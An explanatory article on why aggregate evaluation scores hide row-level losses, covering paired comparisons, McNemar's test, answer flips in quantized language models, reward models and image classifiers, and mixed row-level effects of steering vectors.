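# Aggregate metrics, row-level failures and paired-example review in model evaluation

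## Scores, rows and pairs

Model evaluation means running an AI model on a set of test examples, scoring its outputs and summarising the scores. Developers use it to choose between an old model and a new one, or to check whether a change such as a rewritten prompt has helped. The summary is nearly always an average, which can rise even when the new version fails on many examples that the old version handled correctly. Anyone who relied on the old version for those cases is then worse off with the new one, despite its higher score.

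Finding such examples requires reading them, which is usually called error analysis. Two other terms are useful but not standard. A *failure specimen* is an example that the new version fails on, which an analyst keeps and shows in full with both versions' outputs. A *counterexample table* lists examples that go against a claim based on averages, along with the outputs, scores, causes and how the analyst selected them. Both need records that most published evaluations leave out.

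### The table behind a score

Every aggregate score is computed from a table in which each row holds one test example, also called an item or an instance, with its outputs and scores. When two things are compared, such as an old model and a new one, each is called a condition and has its own column of scores. The grader assigns the scores, and it can be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person or sometimes a second model. The simplest grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the arithmetic easiest to follow. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues note in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023) that a score can also record how fast a system finished, how good its output was or how much reward it collected.

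Here are four rows from an invented evaluation of 1,000 short questions, with the averages over all 1,000 at the bottom:

| Row | Question | Answer key | Old model | New model | Old score | New score | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 × 6 | 102 | 112 | 102 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Chemical symbol for tungsten | W | W | Tu | 1 | 0 | −1 |
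| 4 | Year the Suez Canal opened | 1869 | 1859 | 1867 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| … | | | | | … | … | … |
| Mean | | | | | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |

The aggregate score of a condition is one number computed over all its rows. For N rows with scores s₁ to s_N, it is usually the mean, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N. When the scores are ones and zeros, the mean is the share of right answers, or accuracy. The old model's 700 right answers make 70% and the new model's 720 make 72%, so the difference in means is 2 percentage points. Averaging the last column, which gives new minus old for each row, produces the same result. The two methods always agree when both conditions cover the same rows, but only the second lets the analyst see what happened to each row. An aggregate claim is a statement about the two conditions that rests on aggregate scores, such as concluding from the 2-point difference that the new model is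 better at these questions.

Plotting the result adds no information. A bar chart of this evaluation summarizes 2,000 scores as two bars, one at 70 and the other at 72. A line plot has more points, perhaps one for each checkpoint during training or each strength of an intervention, but each point is still the mean of a whole column, and the line doesn't trace any single row. In *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, a review of 703 physiology articles, Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015) call such figures "visual tables". They show three sets of paired measurements that produce practically the same bar chart because their means and standard errors are almost identical. In the first set, every subject's value goes up; in the second, there is no consistent change; and the third looks like a mixture of people who responded and people who did not.

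### Eighty gained, sixty lost

Suppose the 1,000 invented rows divide up like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| **Old model wrong** | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| **Total** | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The 80 are gained rows, which were wrong under the old condition and right under the new one. The 60 are lost rows, also called regressions or negative flips, which were right under the old condition and wrong under the new one. The two conditions agree in score on the remaining 860 rows, with both right on 640 and both wrong on 220. Rows with matching scores can still have different answers, as on the Suez question, where the two models give different wrong years.

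The old model's right answers number 640 + 60 and the new model's 640 + 80. Subtract one from the other and the 640 drops out, leaving 80 − 60 = 20 rows, or 2% of the test. In general:

net change = (gained rows − lost rows) / all rows

This is the change in accuracy exactly, not an approximation to it. The 860 rows of agreement contribute nothing, so the whole improvement comes from 140 rows on which the new model came out ahead by 80 to 60. (With finer-grained scores the two-by-two table no longer works as it stands, though the column of differences does.)

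The 60 lost rows are 6% of the test, but 8.6% of the 700 questions that the old model answered correctly. The second figure is more relevant to a user who had come to rely on those correct answers. Some of the 60 may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run.

### What pairing adds

The two-by-two table is possible only because both models answered the same questions. A paired example is one row run under both conditions, with the two outputs side by side. Few other fields can get paired examples so easily. In an ordinary drug trial, each patient receives either the drug or the comparison treatment. If a patient on the drug gets worse, the investigators can't find out how that patient would have done without it, so they have to compare group averages. Some trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but the first may have changed the patient's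 body before the second begins. Wang (2025) draws the same contrast in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, noting that no one can undo a medical treatment, or make a person completely forget an earlier thought, to get a fresh sample. Answering a test question doesn't change it, so an analyst can give it to the new model, or to the old one again, as long as each run starts afresh.

Pairing makes the comparison of averages sharper as well. Wang's illustration is an exam. If one model scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. If both models sat the same paper, that explanation is gone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the algebra, which starts from the variance of a difference between two scores:

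Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

Variance measures how widely scores spread from row to row. Covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together across rows. The covariance term is large when the models tend to get the same questions wrong, but an analyst can't use it if each model answered a separate set of questions.

In the invented example, the variances are 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 and 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The covariance is the share of rows right under both conditions minus the product of the two accuracies, or 0.640 − 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.136. Dividing the variance of the difference by 1,000 and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the 2-point gain would typically move if both models were run again on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The standard error is 2.0 points without the covariance term and 1.2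 points with it. The gain is 1.7 times the smaller standard error, somewhat short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so this example is not a firm result.

Miller calls the extra precision "free" because it requires no additional questions. Wang illustrates its size with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, pairing reduces the smallest statistically significant lead from about 11 points to about 8.

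Paired comparisons depend on the rows matching, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and tried to match their row-level scores to the official ones. On one benchmark, the two sets had no examples in common, although both were produced by the same procedure. They traced the mismatch to a change of row order in the data-processing software. The two averages alone would have given no reason to suspect it.

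### What two averages leave out

Suppose a developer reports only that the old model scored 70% and the new one 72% on the same 1,000 rows. The new model could have gained 20 rows and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 280. In the second case, it answers every question the old model missed but fails on two-fifths of those the old model got right. Any whole number of losses from 0 to 280 fits the same two averages. The two extremes are very different for someone deciding whether to switch models.

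Knowing the correlation between the two models' scores would narrow this down a good deal. Miller asks developers who compare models to report it, along with the paired differences and their standard errors. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For right-or-wrong scores, a reader who knows the correlation, the two accuracies and the number of rows can rebuild the whole two-by-two table. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.66, so the reader can work out that 640 rows were right under both conditions, give or take one, and from there find the 60 lost rows. The reader still cannot tell which 60 they are, whether they have anything in common, or whether the new answers are harmless slips or dangerous advice.

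Burnell and colleagues made this complaint about AI evaluation as a whole in *Science* in April 2023. They argued that an aggregate score is a poor guide to what a system will do in any one case, and that the row-by-row results that would let other people break down the aggregates are rarely available. One of their examples is a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and about lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time, so the overall accuracy is little help in predicting how it would treat one particular face. The 90% also depends on which faces are in the test. They note that if the same classifier were tested only on light-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise sharply with no change in what it can do.

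The face classifier is a single system with uneven errors. Their breast cancer screening example is closer to the two-by-two table. An AI system did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed some cancers that all six had caught. If the radiologists are the old condition and the AI system is the new one, those cancers are lost rows. The researchers who examined these cases could not easily explain why the system missed them.

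Averages are still useful. Burnell and colleagues grant that an aggregate gives information at a glance and allows simple comparisons. Someone who will send a model thousands of questions much like those in the test, and who cares equally about each, can learn much of what they need from accuracy. But people usually care about some questions more than others, and a plain mean gives every row or task the same weight even if nobody would choose those weights. On BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, understanding sports counts for as much in the overall score as causal reasoning.

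According to the *Science* article, only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully report row-level results. That figure was in circulation in 2023, but it comes from an older study, *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which sampled 400 papers from IJCAI (2013 and 2016) and AAAI (2014 and 2016) and found 325 that reported empirical work. The study recorded whether each paper shared its results, meaning the actual output of the experiment, such as the classes or decisions a program produced. *On Reproducible AI* (Gundersen, Gil and Aha, 2018) reports that 4% did, which is about a dozen papers. The figure therefore describes papers from before the era of large language models, and it counts shared outputs rather than scored rows. It is decent evidence that sharing such results was rare in the mid-2010s, but only indirect evidence about 2023.

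According to Burnell and colleagues, row-level results are scarce because cleaning, documenting and maintaining them takes work that earns little credit, and because conference page limits discourage detailed reporting. They add that some researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up work first. They recommend that evaluators release every recorded result for each system on each instance, along with the labels and any annotations, unless privacy or practical constraints prevent it. They cite HELM as proof that this is possible, since its developers released instance-by-instance results for a variety of models across the whole benchmark.

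Little had changed three years later. Batzner and colleagues find that evaluators still often reduce results to aggregate scores in a table and that standardised example-level data remain rare. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper that introduces an archive named OpenEval, calls for releases of such data to become the norm. The database that Batzner and colleagues maintain held more than 200,000 aggregate results by May 2026. For each evaluation, it also accepts an optional companion file with one line per example, which can hold the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score. To build a paired table, a reader needs two such files covering the same examples, one for each condition.

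## How gains and losses cancel in an average

The range of 0 to 280 lost rows in the invented evaluation follows from a rule that holds for any two accuracies. Write a for the old accuracy and b for the new one. Every lost row was right under the old condition, so the lost share can't be larger than a. Every lost row is also wrong under the new condition, which caps the share at 1 − b. At the other end, if accuracy fell, the new model must have lost at least enough rows to account for the fall. Put together:

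max(0, a − b) ≤ lost share ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

If the old model scores 70% and the new model scores 72% on the same rows, the lost share (rows the old model got right and the new model got wrong) can be anywhere from 0% to 28%. It can't exceed 28% because the new model got only 28% of rows wrong. The gained share is always 2 points higher than the lost share, so churn, the sum of the two, can be anywhere from 2% to 58%.

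How much the rule helps depends on the scores. Two models that both score 98% can differ in score on at most 4% of rows. Two that both score 50% could agree on every row or on none. A benchmark that both models have nearly mastered therefore limits losses quite tightly, while a hard one tells a reader very little. If a report gives churn as well as the two accuracies, the uncertainty disappears:

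lost share = (churn − net change) / 2

Several of the studies below report churn and net change without the losses, and this formula recovers them.

### A test that uses only the changed rows

Here are three ways for a new model to finish 20 rows ahead in 1,000, with accuracies of 70% and 72% each time:

| Gained | Lost | Churn | Paired standard error | McNemar's z | Unpaired z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
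| 20 | 0 | 2% | 0.4 points | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 60 | 14% | 1.2 points | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 280 | 58% | 2.4 points | 0.8 | 1.0 |

McNemar's z comes from a test that the statistician of that name published in 1947. Suppose the two conditions are equally accurate on questions of this kind. A row that changes is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the changed rows behave like tosses of a fair coin. In n tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails typically strays from zero by about √n. The test divides the observed difference by that amount:

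z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

Chance alone produces a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. By that standard, 20 gains and no losses is very strong evidence of an improvement, 80 gains against 60 losses falls short of the threshold, and chance could easily produce 300 against 280. When few rows have changed, the √n approximation is rough, and exact coin-toss probabilities are safer. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version to check whether compression has damaged a language model. This version tests only for harm, by calculating how often a fair coin would produce at least as many losses as were observed.

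An unpaired test gives the same standard error, 2.0 points, in all three cases because it uses only the two accuracies and the number of rows, which don't change. That is too large in the first two cases and too small in the third. If the two models' errors were independent, their scores would differ on about 41% of these rows (0.70 × 0.28 + 0.30 × 0.72). In the third case they differ on 58%, so the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one.

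Real pairs of models seldom look like that, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang measured the paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference is close to a(1 − a), the variance of a single model's scores at accuracy a. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance of the difference equals the churn minus the square of the net change, so it is almost exactly the churn. By Wang's rule of thumb, two language models with the same 70% accuracy will typically differ in score on about 21% of rows, and each will be the only one right on roughly a tenth of the test. Some of these differences are due to run-to-run chance.

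A test needs more rows when churn is higher. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance threshold needs about 2,700 rows if churn is 14% and about 11,400 if it is 58%. The invented evaluation had only 1,000 rows, too few to detect such a gain reliably.

The calculation assumes that rows are independent, and they often aren't. Reading tests have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this by computing the standard error from groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages, this made the standard error of a single model's score about three times as large. The same correction applies to paired differences, and an analyst who skips it can mistake a few misread passages for a general decline.

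McNemar's test is also easy to over-interpret. It tests the net change, so a significant result doesn't show that losses were few. If the third case had covered 10,000 rows with the same proportions, z would be 2.6 and most readers would accept that the new model was better, even though it got 2,800 rows wrong that the old model had got right.

### Flips in compressed language models

Much of the evidence that this happens in practice comes from compression. Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Developers usually defend it by showing that benchmark accuracy barely changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers from Llama 2 and Yi chat models with those from copies produced by six quantization schemes, using seven benchmarks. They counted *flips*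 (the same thing as churn), which are answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The paper reports that the compressed models' accuracy stayed within 0 to 2% of the original while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The 13.6% comes from the smallest Llama 2 chat model, compressed with a scheme called SmoothQuant and tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its accuracy fell by 2.36 points from 47.21%, which is slightly outside that range. In that test, 8.0% of rows went from right to wrong and 5.6% went from wrong to right. The appendix has a cleaner example. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ model scored 69.522%, the same as the original to three decimal places, while 12.4% of its answers flipped, about 6.2% each way.

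Compression doesn't always cause this many flips. One of the six schemes, which reduced the weights to 8 bits and left the rest of the computation at 16, never flipped more than 1.4% of MMLU answers. Larger models generally had fewer flips than smaller ones, and easy benchmarks produced fewer than hard ones.

Dutta and colleagues believe they were the first to identify flips caused by compression, though similar counts are older. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) cites a 2021 measure called label loyalty, which tracked changed labels in compressed versions of the language model BERT, and work dating back to 2016 on churn between retrained models. Later compression studies have adopted Dutta and colleagues' 2024 measure, including *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which sums flips to wrong and flips to correct across five compressed formats.

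Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers define a flip the same way. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and say that including them would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, count every changed answer. They found that a 6-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model answered 15.8% of 8,398 questions differently from the 8-bit copy, with accuracies of 49.8% and 49.5%. The 15.8% figure would be lower under Dutta and colleagues' 2024 definition.

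### Why the two directions nearly balance

The balance between gains and losses seems odd at first, because random disturbance should do more harm than good. On a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, but a wrong answer that changes has only one right option among the other three. A model that is usually right also has more right answers to lose.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the *top margin*, the gap between the probabilities a model gives its top two options. Quantization introduces small errors into the model's numbers, which shift these probabilities slightly. A small shift can swap the top two options if their probabilities are 0.41 and 0.39, but not if they are 0.90 and 0.05. The errors seem to narrow the gap about as often as they widen it. In Felicio's measurements of next-word choices across 372 compressed or perturbed models,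 the disturbance narrowed the gap in a median of 50.4% of the cases where the top two options were close.

Narrow margins between the top two options are more common among wrong answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average top margin was 0.72 when the model was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. A disturbance of the same size therefore changes a larger fraction of the wrong answers. The wrong answers that change become right more than a third of the time, because the three remaining options aren't equally likely and the right one is often the runner-up.

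The published figures for a 4-bit copy of that model show how the numbers work out. Per 1,000 MMLU questions:

- The original got about 535 right, and compression turned 33 of these (6%) into wrong answers.
- The original got about 465 wrong, and compression changed 68 of these (nearly 15%).
- Of the 68, 31 landed on the right option and 37 on another wrong one.

The copy lost 33 rows and gained 31, and accuracy fell by 0.15 points. If only a third of the 68 had ended up on the right option, the copy would have gained 23 rows, and accuracy would have fallen by about one point.

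Gains and losses cancel only if the share of wrong answers that become right is a / (1 − a) times the share of right answers that become wrong, where a is the initial accuracy. This factor is 1.15 at 53.5% accuracy and 9 at 90%, where few wrong answers are left to correct. Near-perfect cancellation should therefore be harder to find on tests that a model already does well on.

### Reward models and image classifiers

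Reward models are a good test of this because many are right about nine times in ten. A reward model scores candidate answers so that a developer can train another model on the scores or pick the best candidate. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed several reward models to 4 bits and had them choose the better answer in each of 2,985 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. One small Llama-based model scored 88.41% before compression and 88.38% after. Compression changed 119 of its decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The gains and losses nearly cancelled because compression reversed about 17% of the model's wrong decisions and only 2.3% of its much more numerous right ones. Each pair has only two candidates, so every wrong decision that changes becomes right, which helps the gains offset the losses.

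This was the most balanced result in their main table. All 24 combinations of model and compression method lost some accuracy. In 19 of them, losses outnumbered gains by a statistically significant margin under McNemar's test, though four of those 19 were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. In the worst case, the compressed model lost 265 correct decisions and gained 101. Exact cancellation is possible but unusual for models this accurate.

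Image classifiers show a similar mixture of gains and losses. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted public models with four software tools that prepare models for phones and servers, then compared the converted models' decisions with the originals' on 7,854 images. Conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. An 8-bit conversion of ResNet 50, a standard image classifier, corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by 0.15 points, and McNemar's z is −0.8. Rane reports a flip rate of 4.07%, or about 320 images, but this includes changes from one wrong label to another. Only 216 images, or 2.8%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

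Only 4 of Rane's 14 main 8-bit vision conversions reliably kept accuracy within a point of the original. Most of the others did damage that was obvious without paired examples, and one lost 84 points.

Where accuracy held, most flips occurred when the model's top two classes had similar probabilities, as the top-margin explanation predicts. In one typical case, the original ResNet 50 called a dog a golden retriever with probability 0.14, against 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and a converted copy reversed their order. On the two mobile networks, where conversion severely reduced accuracy, the margin was much less useful for identifying flips. Rane had predicted that it would work for every conversion, and reports that this was wrong. The explanation covers only small disturbances, because large ones also change confident answers.

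Which borderline predictions change depends partly on chance. Converting a model to 8 bits usually requires a small sample of inputs to set the numerical ranges. When Rane converted the same ResNet 50 twice, using different samples of 256 images, the two copies disagreed on 3.44% of the test set, nearly as often as the first copy disagreed with the original. A list of lost rows from one build may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even with the same software and settings.

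### "As capable" and "a drop-in replacement"

If the compressed model gets as many answers right as before, each answer it lost is offset by one it gained, so a developer could still ask why the changes matter. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the benchmark. They also describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed, and say the change may or may not lead to visible harm.

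Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the new model is *as capable* as the old one, it concerns net change, and flips that cancel don't count against it. If the claim is that the new model is *a drop-in replacement*, it means that switching won't affect the people and programs that rely on the old model, and churn is direct evidence against it. Felicio's examples of systems that need this kind of agreement include stored outputs and regression tests between model versions. The drop-in claim matters most for compression, which aims to imitate the original model. A developer releasing a smarter model wants some answers to change and has to weigh the losses against the gains.

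The strongest criticism of the flips measure comes from Kübler and colleagues, who ran several compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 test questions. One version flipped 8.71% of scores and another 9.03%. The first had about as many gains as losses, roughly 1,100 of each, and its accuracy rose by 0.04 points. The second had roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, well inside the 2% that Dutta and colleagues called negligible, but under the exact test, an imbalance that large would have a probability of about 1 in 60,000 if the model were no worse. The second version had degraded, but neither the size of the drop nor the number of flips would have distinguished it from the first. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports a related limit on a different measure, how far a compressed model's probabilities have moved from the original's. This distance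 consistently predicts how many answers will change, but it predicts whether they change for better or worse only on some tasks and at some levels of quality.

Kübler and colleagues also found flips without compression. Rerunning the same model with the same command flipped 1.3% of scores, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%, because tiny rounding differences build up during the computation. They conclude that accuracy, properly tested, is a better guide to degradation than flips are. That seems right for the claim about capability, but it doesn't support the other claim, since 8.71% is about three times the highest rate they saw without compression. The first version was as accurate as the original, but its scores matched the original's noticeably less often than a rerun's would have.

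Dutta and colleagues try to show that flips matter for capability too. They use MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and have GPT-4 score them out of ten. The largest Llama 2 chat model scored 7.43. Its 8-bit and 4-bit copies under one scheme scored 7.06 and 7.02, although both were within a point of the original on MMLU. Dutta and colleagues also read the conversations, found about 30 with similar problems, and print ten of them. The 4-bit copy often ignored instructions. For example, when asked for a story beginning with a given sentence, it began with something else.

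All six compressed copies of the largest model scored below the original, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because all six are compared with the same baseline score. If GPT-4 scored the original too high, all six would look worse. One of them had flipped only 0.26% of MMLU answers and still scored 0.21 lower, so a good part of the gap may be noise. The 4-bit copy of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.29 higher than its original. The authors, who give no error bars, attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring, and the same noise could account for some of the falls.

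The reading of the conversations also has limits, and the authors acknowledge that it is subjective and may not be representative. Their first printed example asks what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases. Both compressed copies output a smaller orbit with a period that lengthens or stays the same, which is wrong because smaller orbits have shorter periods. But the original's explanation, which the authors mark as correct, reaches the expected answer through incorrect physics, since it holds the satellite's potential energy constant while raising its altitude.

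Even if the MT-Bench decline is real, it is a decline in another average. It would show that there was damage elsewhere that MMLU accuracy didn't reflect, and that flips were some indication of it, but not that flips are harmful when they cancel on the task people use the model for.

Shewale and colleagues come closer to testing that. Using the reward model with 60 losses and 59 gains, they had the original and compressed versions each pick the best of 64 candidate solutions for each of 1,000 maths problems. The two versions picked different candidates on 50.3% of the problems, partly because of ties, but the final answer differed on only 4.5%. The original's picks were right slightly more often, by 0.8 points, but the interval around that figure includes zero. The compressed version is therefore close to a drop-in replacement when only the final answer matters, but users who are shown the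 full solution would see a different one on about half the problems.

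## Uneven effects behind an averaged plot

Counting gained and lost rows works only for right-or-wrong scores. Many evaluations use scores that vary by degree, such as a rating out of ten, the overlap between a translation and a reference text, or how strongly a model favours one answer over another. With these scores, some rows may improve slightly while others get much worse. An analyst can see this only by looking at the row differences, which are in the new-minus-old column of the paired table.

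### A precise average over mixed rows

Suppose an intervention raises a score by 0.5 on average across 500 rows, and the row differences have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation describes how widely the row differences spread around their mean. The standard error describes how precisely the evaluation has measured that mean, and it is much smaller:

standard error = standard deviation / √N = 2 / √500 ≈ 0.09

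The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 0.32 to 0.68. A plot would show a point at 0.5 with short error bars well clear of zero. Readers would rightly conclude that the average went up, but they might also mistakenly assume that nearly every row did. If the differences follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, zero is only a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, so about 40% of rows, or 200 of the 500, have lower scores than before.

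More data doesn't help with this. With 50,000 rows, the interval would narrow to 0.48–0.52, but about 40% of rows would still have got worse.

A reader can sometimes recover the spread of the per-example differences by multiplying the standard error by √N, but only if the error bar is for the average paired difference, not for the old and new averages separately.

The 40% figure also depends on the row differences following a bell curve. The patterns below all have a mean difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so their plotted points and error bars would be identical.

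| Pattern | Rows that rise | Rows that fall | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | About 300, by varying amounts | About 200, by varying amounts | +0.5 |
| A few large gains | 50, by 6.5 each | 450, by about 0.17 each | −0.17 |
| A few large losses | 450, by about 1.17 each | 50, by 5.5 each | +1.17 |

### Mean, median and share improved

The mean difference works well as a summary when a gain on one row can make up for a loss on another, as with hours of work saved. The median difference describes the row in the middle, and a few extreme rows barely affect it. The share of rows that improved does not reflect the size of each change, so a tiny gain counts as much as a huge one.

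When there are a few large gains, these summaries conflict. The mean has risen by 0.5, but the median difference is negative and 90% of rows have got worse. Significance tests conflict too. In a paired t-test, the new condition is 5.6 standard errors ahead. The sign test, which applies the coin-toss calculation from McNemar's test to the rows that rose and fell, gives a z of −17.9, strongly favouring the old condition. Both results are valid because the t-test assesses whether the new condition is better on average, while the sign test assesses whether it is better on most rows.

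The choice of summary often changes which system wins. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) re-analysed 296 evaluation setups from machine translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. They ranked systems by mean score, by median score and by Bradley–Terry, a paired method. For two systems, Bradley–Terry favours the one that scores higher on more rows. The mean and Bradley–Terry rankings differed on the order of 9% of system pairs and on the best system in 40% of setups. The mean and median rankings differed less often, on 4% of pairs and on the best system in 18% of setups.

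The mean and the paired method can disagree on 9% of system pairs yet pick different winners in 40% of setups, because each setup had about 250 pairs on average and swapping two close leaders is enough to change the winner. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only up to a point, so small samples can't fully explain it.

The medians in that comparison are calculated separately for each system, so they ignore pairing, as the means do. Suppose system A scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five rows, and system B scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1 on the same rows. Both have a mean and a median of 3, but B scores higher on four of the five rows. The difference between the medians is 0, while the median of the row differences (B minus A) is +1. An analyst who wants to know how the systems differ on a typical row needs the median of the differences.

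Peyrard and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with the paired method. They argue that anyone who sides with the mean when the two conflict must believe that the better system does worse on most rows. They consider the objection that a system that is slightly worse on many easy rows but much better on a few hard ones would lose under their method. They answer that if hard rows matter more, the test set should contain more of them.

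That works for a benchmark whose designers can choose the mixture, but it is less convincing when the important rows are also rare in real use, because adding more of them would misrepresent how often they occur. The paired method also shares a weakness with the other summaries. In the case with a few large losses, the mean is up by 0.5, the median difference is +1.17 and 90% of rows have improved, so all three numbers favour the new condition. If the remaining 50 rows are medical questions with newly dangerous answers, a reader couldn't tell from these three numbers. A histogram of the row differences would show the losses, and Peyrard and colleagues' software can draw one.

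With right-or-wrong scores, every gain and every loss is the same size, so the condition with the higher mean always wins more rows.

### Steering vectors

Research on steering vectors has found a positive average effect where the results on individual rows were very mixed. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty or flattery. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model.

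The studies below build their steering vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition. The researchers take a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. In the standard version, they run the model once with each answer attached, record the activations at the answer and subtract one set from the other. The steering vector is itself the mean of these row-level differences over many questions.

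To test the vector, they use new questions and look at the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next word or letter before turning them into probabilities. For example, a question might offer $10 now or $100 after a week. If the behaviour is preferring small immediate rewards, the answer that shows it is $10 now. The logit difference and the effect of steering on one row are:

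m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

effect = m with steering − m without steering

An effect of +1 multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 2.7. A negative effect means that steering pushed the row the wrong way, though the answer may not change. For example, if m falls from 3 to 1, the answer that shows the behaviour is still more likely than the other. Researchers read the logits before the model samples a word, so randomness in sampling can't account for negative effects.

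Earlier work had mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to report and analyse how a steering vector's effect varies from row to row. They tested 40 datasets, most of them covering one behaviour each, on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each row, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and they call a row *anti-steerable* if its slope is negative.

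Every behaviour had rows with negative slopes, and in several datasets these made up almost half the rows. Where steering worked well, the slopes usually formed a single cluster. Where it worked badly, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, and the median fell between them, so it described neither cluster well.

The wording of the answers partly explains the uneven effects. Each question labels its options A and B, and in some datasets the options are simply Yes and No. Tan and colleagues shuffled these so that each label stood for the behaviour equally often, which should have prevented the vector from encoding a particular letter or word. Even so, some vectors worked better when B was the answer showing the behaviour and others when A was, and steering towards Yes was generally easier than towards No. These labels explain much of the variation between rows in some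 datasets, but in others most of it remains unexplained.

Here, the size of the steering effect depends on the label. This differs from a model's ordinary tendency to favour, say, option A, which affects m equally with and without steering and so cancels when the researchers subtract one value of m from the other.

Balanced data can hide the problem. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a vector adds 0.5 towards the behaviour and 2 towards the word Yes. Questions on which Yes shows the behaviour rise by 2.5, and questions on which No shows it fall by 1.5. If the labels are shuffled so that there are equal numbers of each, the push towards Yes cancels out in the mean but still affects every row. The mean is +0.5 and the standard deviation is 2, as in the 500-row example, but here half the rows have moved the wrong way.

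### Better prompts and the follow-up

A natural response is to look for better training examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. The tests used 36 datasets and the same Llama 2 7B chat model, with 250 training questions and 500 test questions for each dataset and prompt type.

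All seven prompt types had a positive mean effect across the datasets, and none clearly outperformed the rest. But about a third of rows moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so the overall share is a poor guide to any one behaviour. The overall share also isn't strictly comparable with Tan and colleagues' results, because Braun and colleagues compared steered and unsteered runs at a single strength instead of fitting a slope.

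The follow-up, Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), is a master's thesis dated June 2025 that appeared online in February 2026. It uses the same model and datasets, so it adds detail but isn't an independent replication. The ranges below are across the seven prompt types:

| Datasets | Mean effect | Rows moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
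| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

The mean effect is positive for every prompt type when averaged over all 36 datasets, but not within every group of datasets, let alone for every row. Even among the six most steerable datasets, where the average effect multiplies the odds by at least eight, roughly one row in ten or more moved the wrong way.

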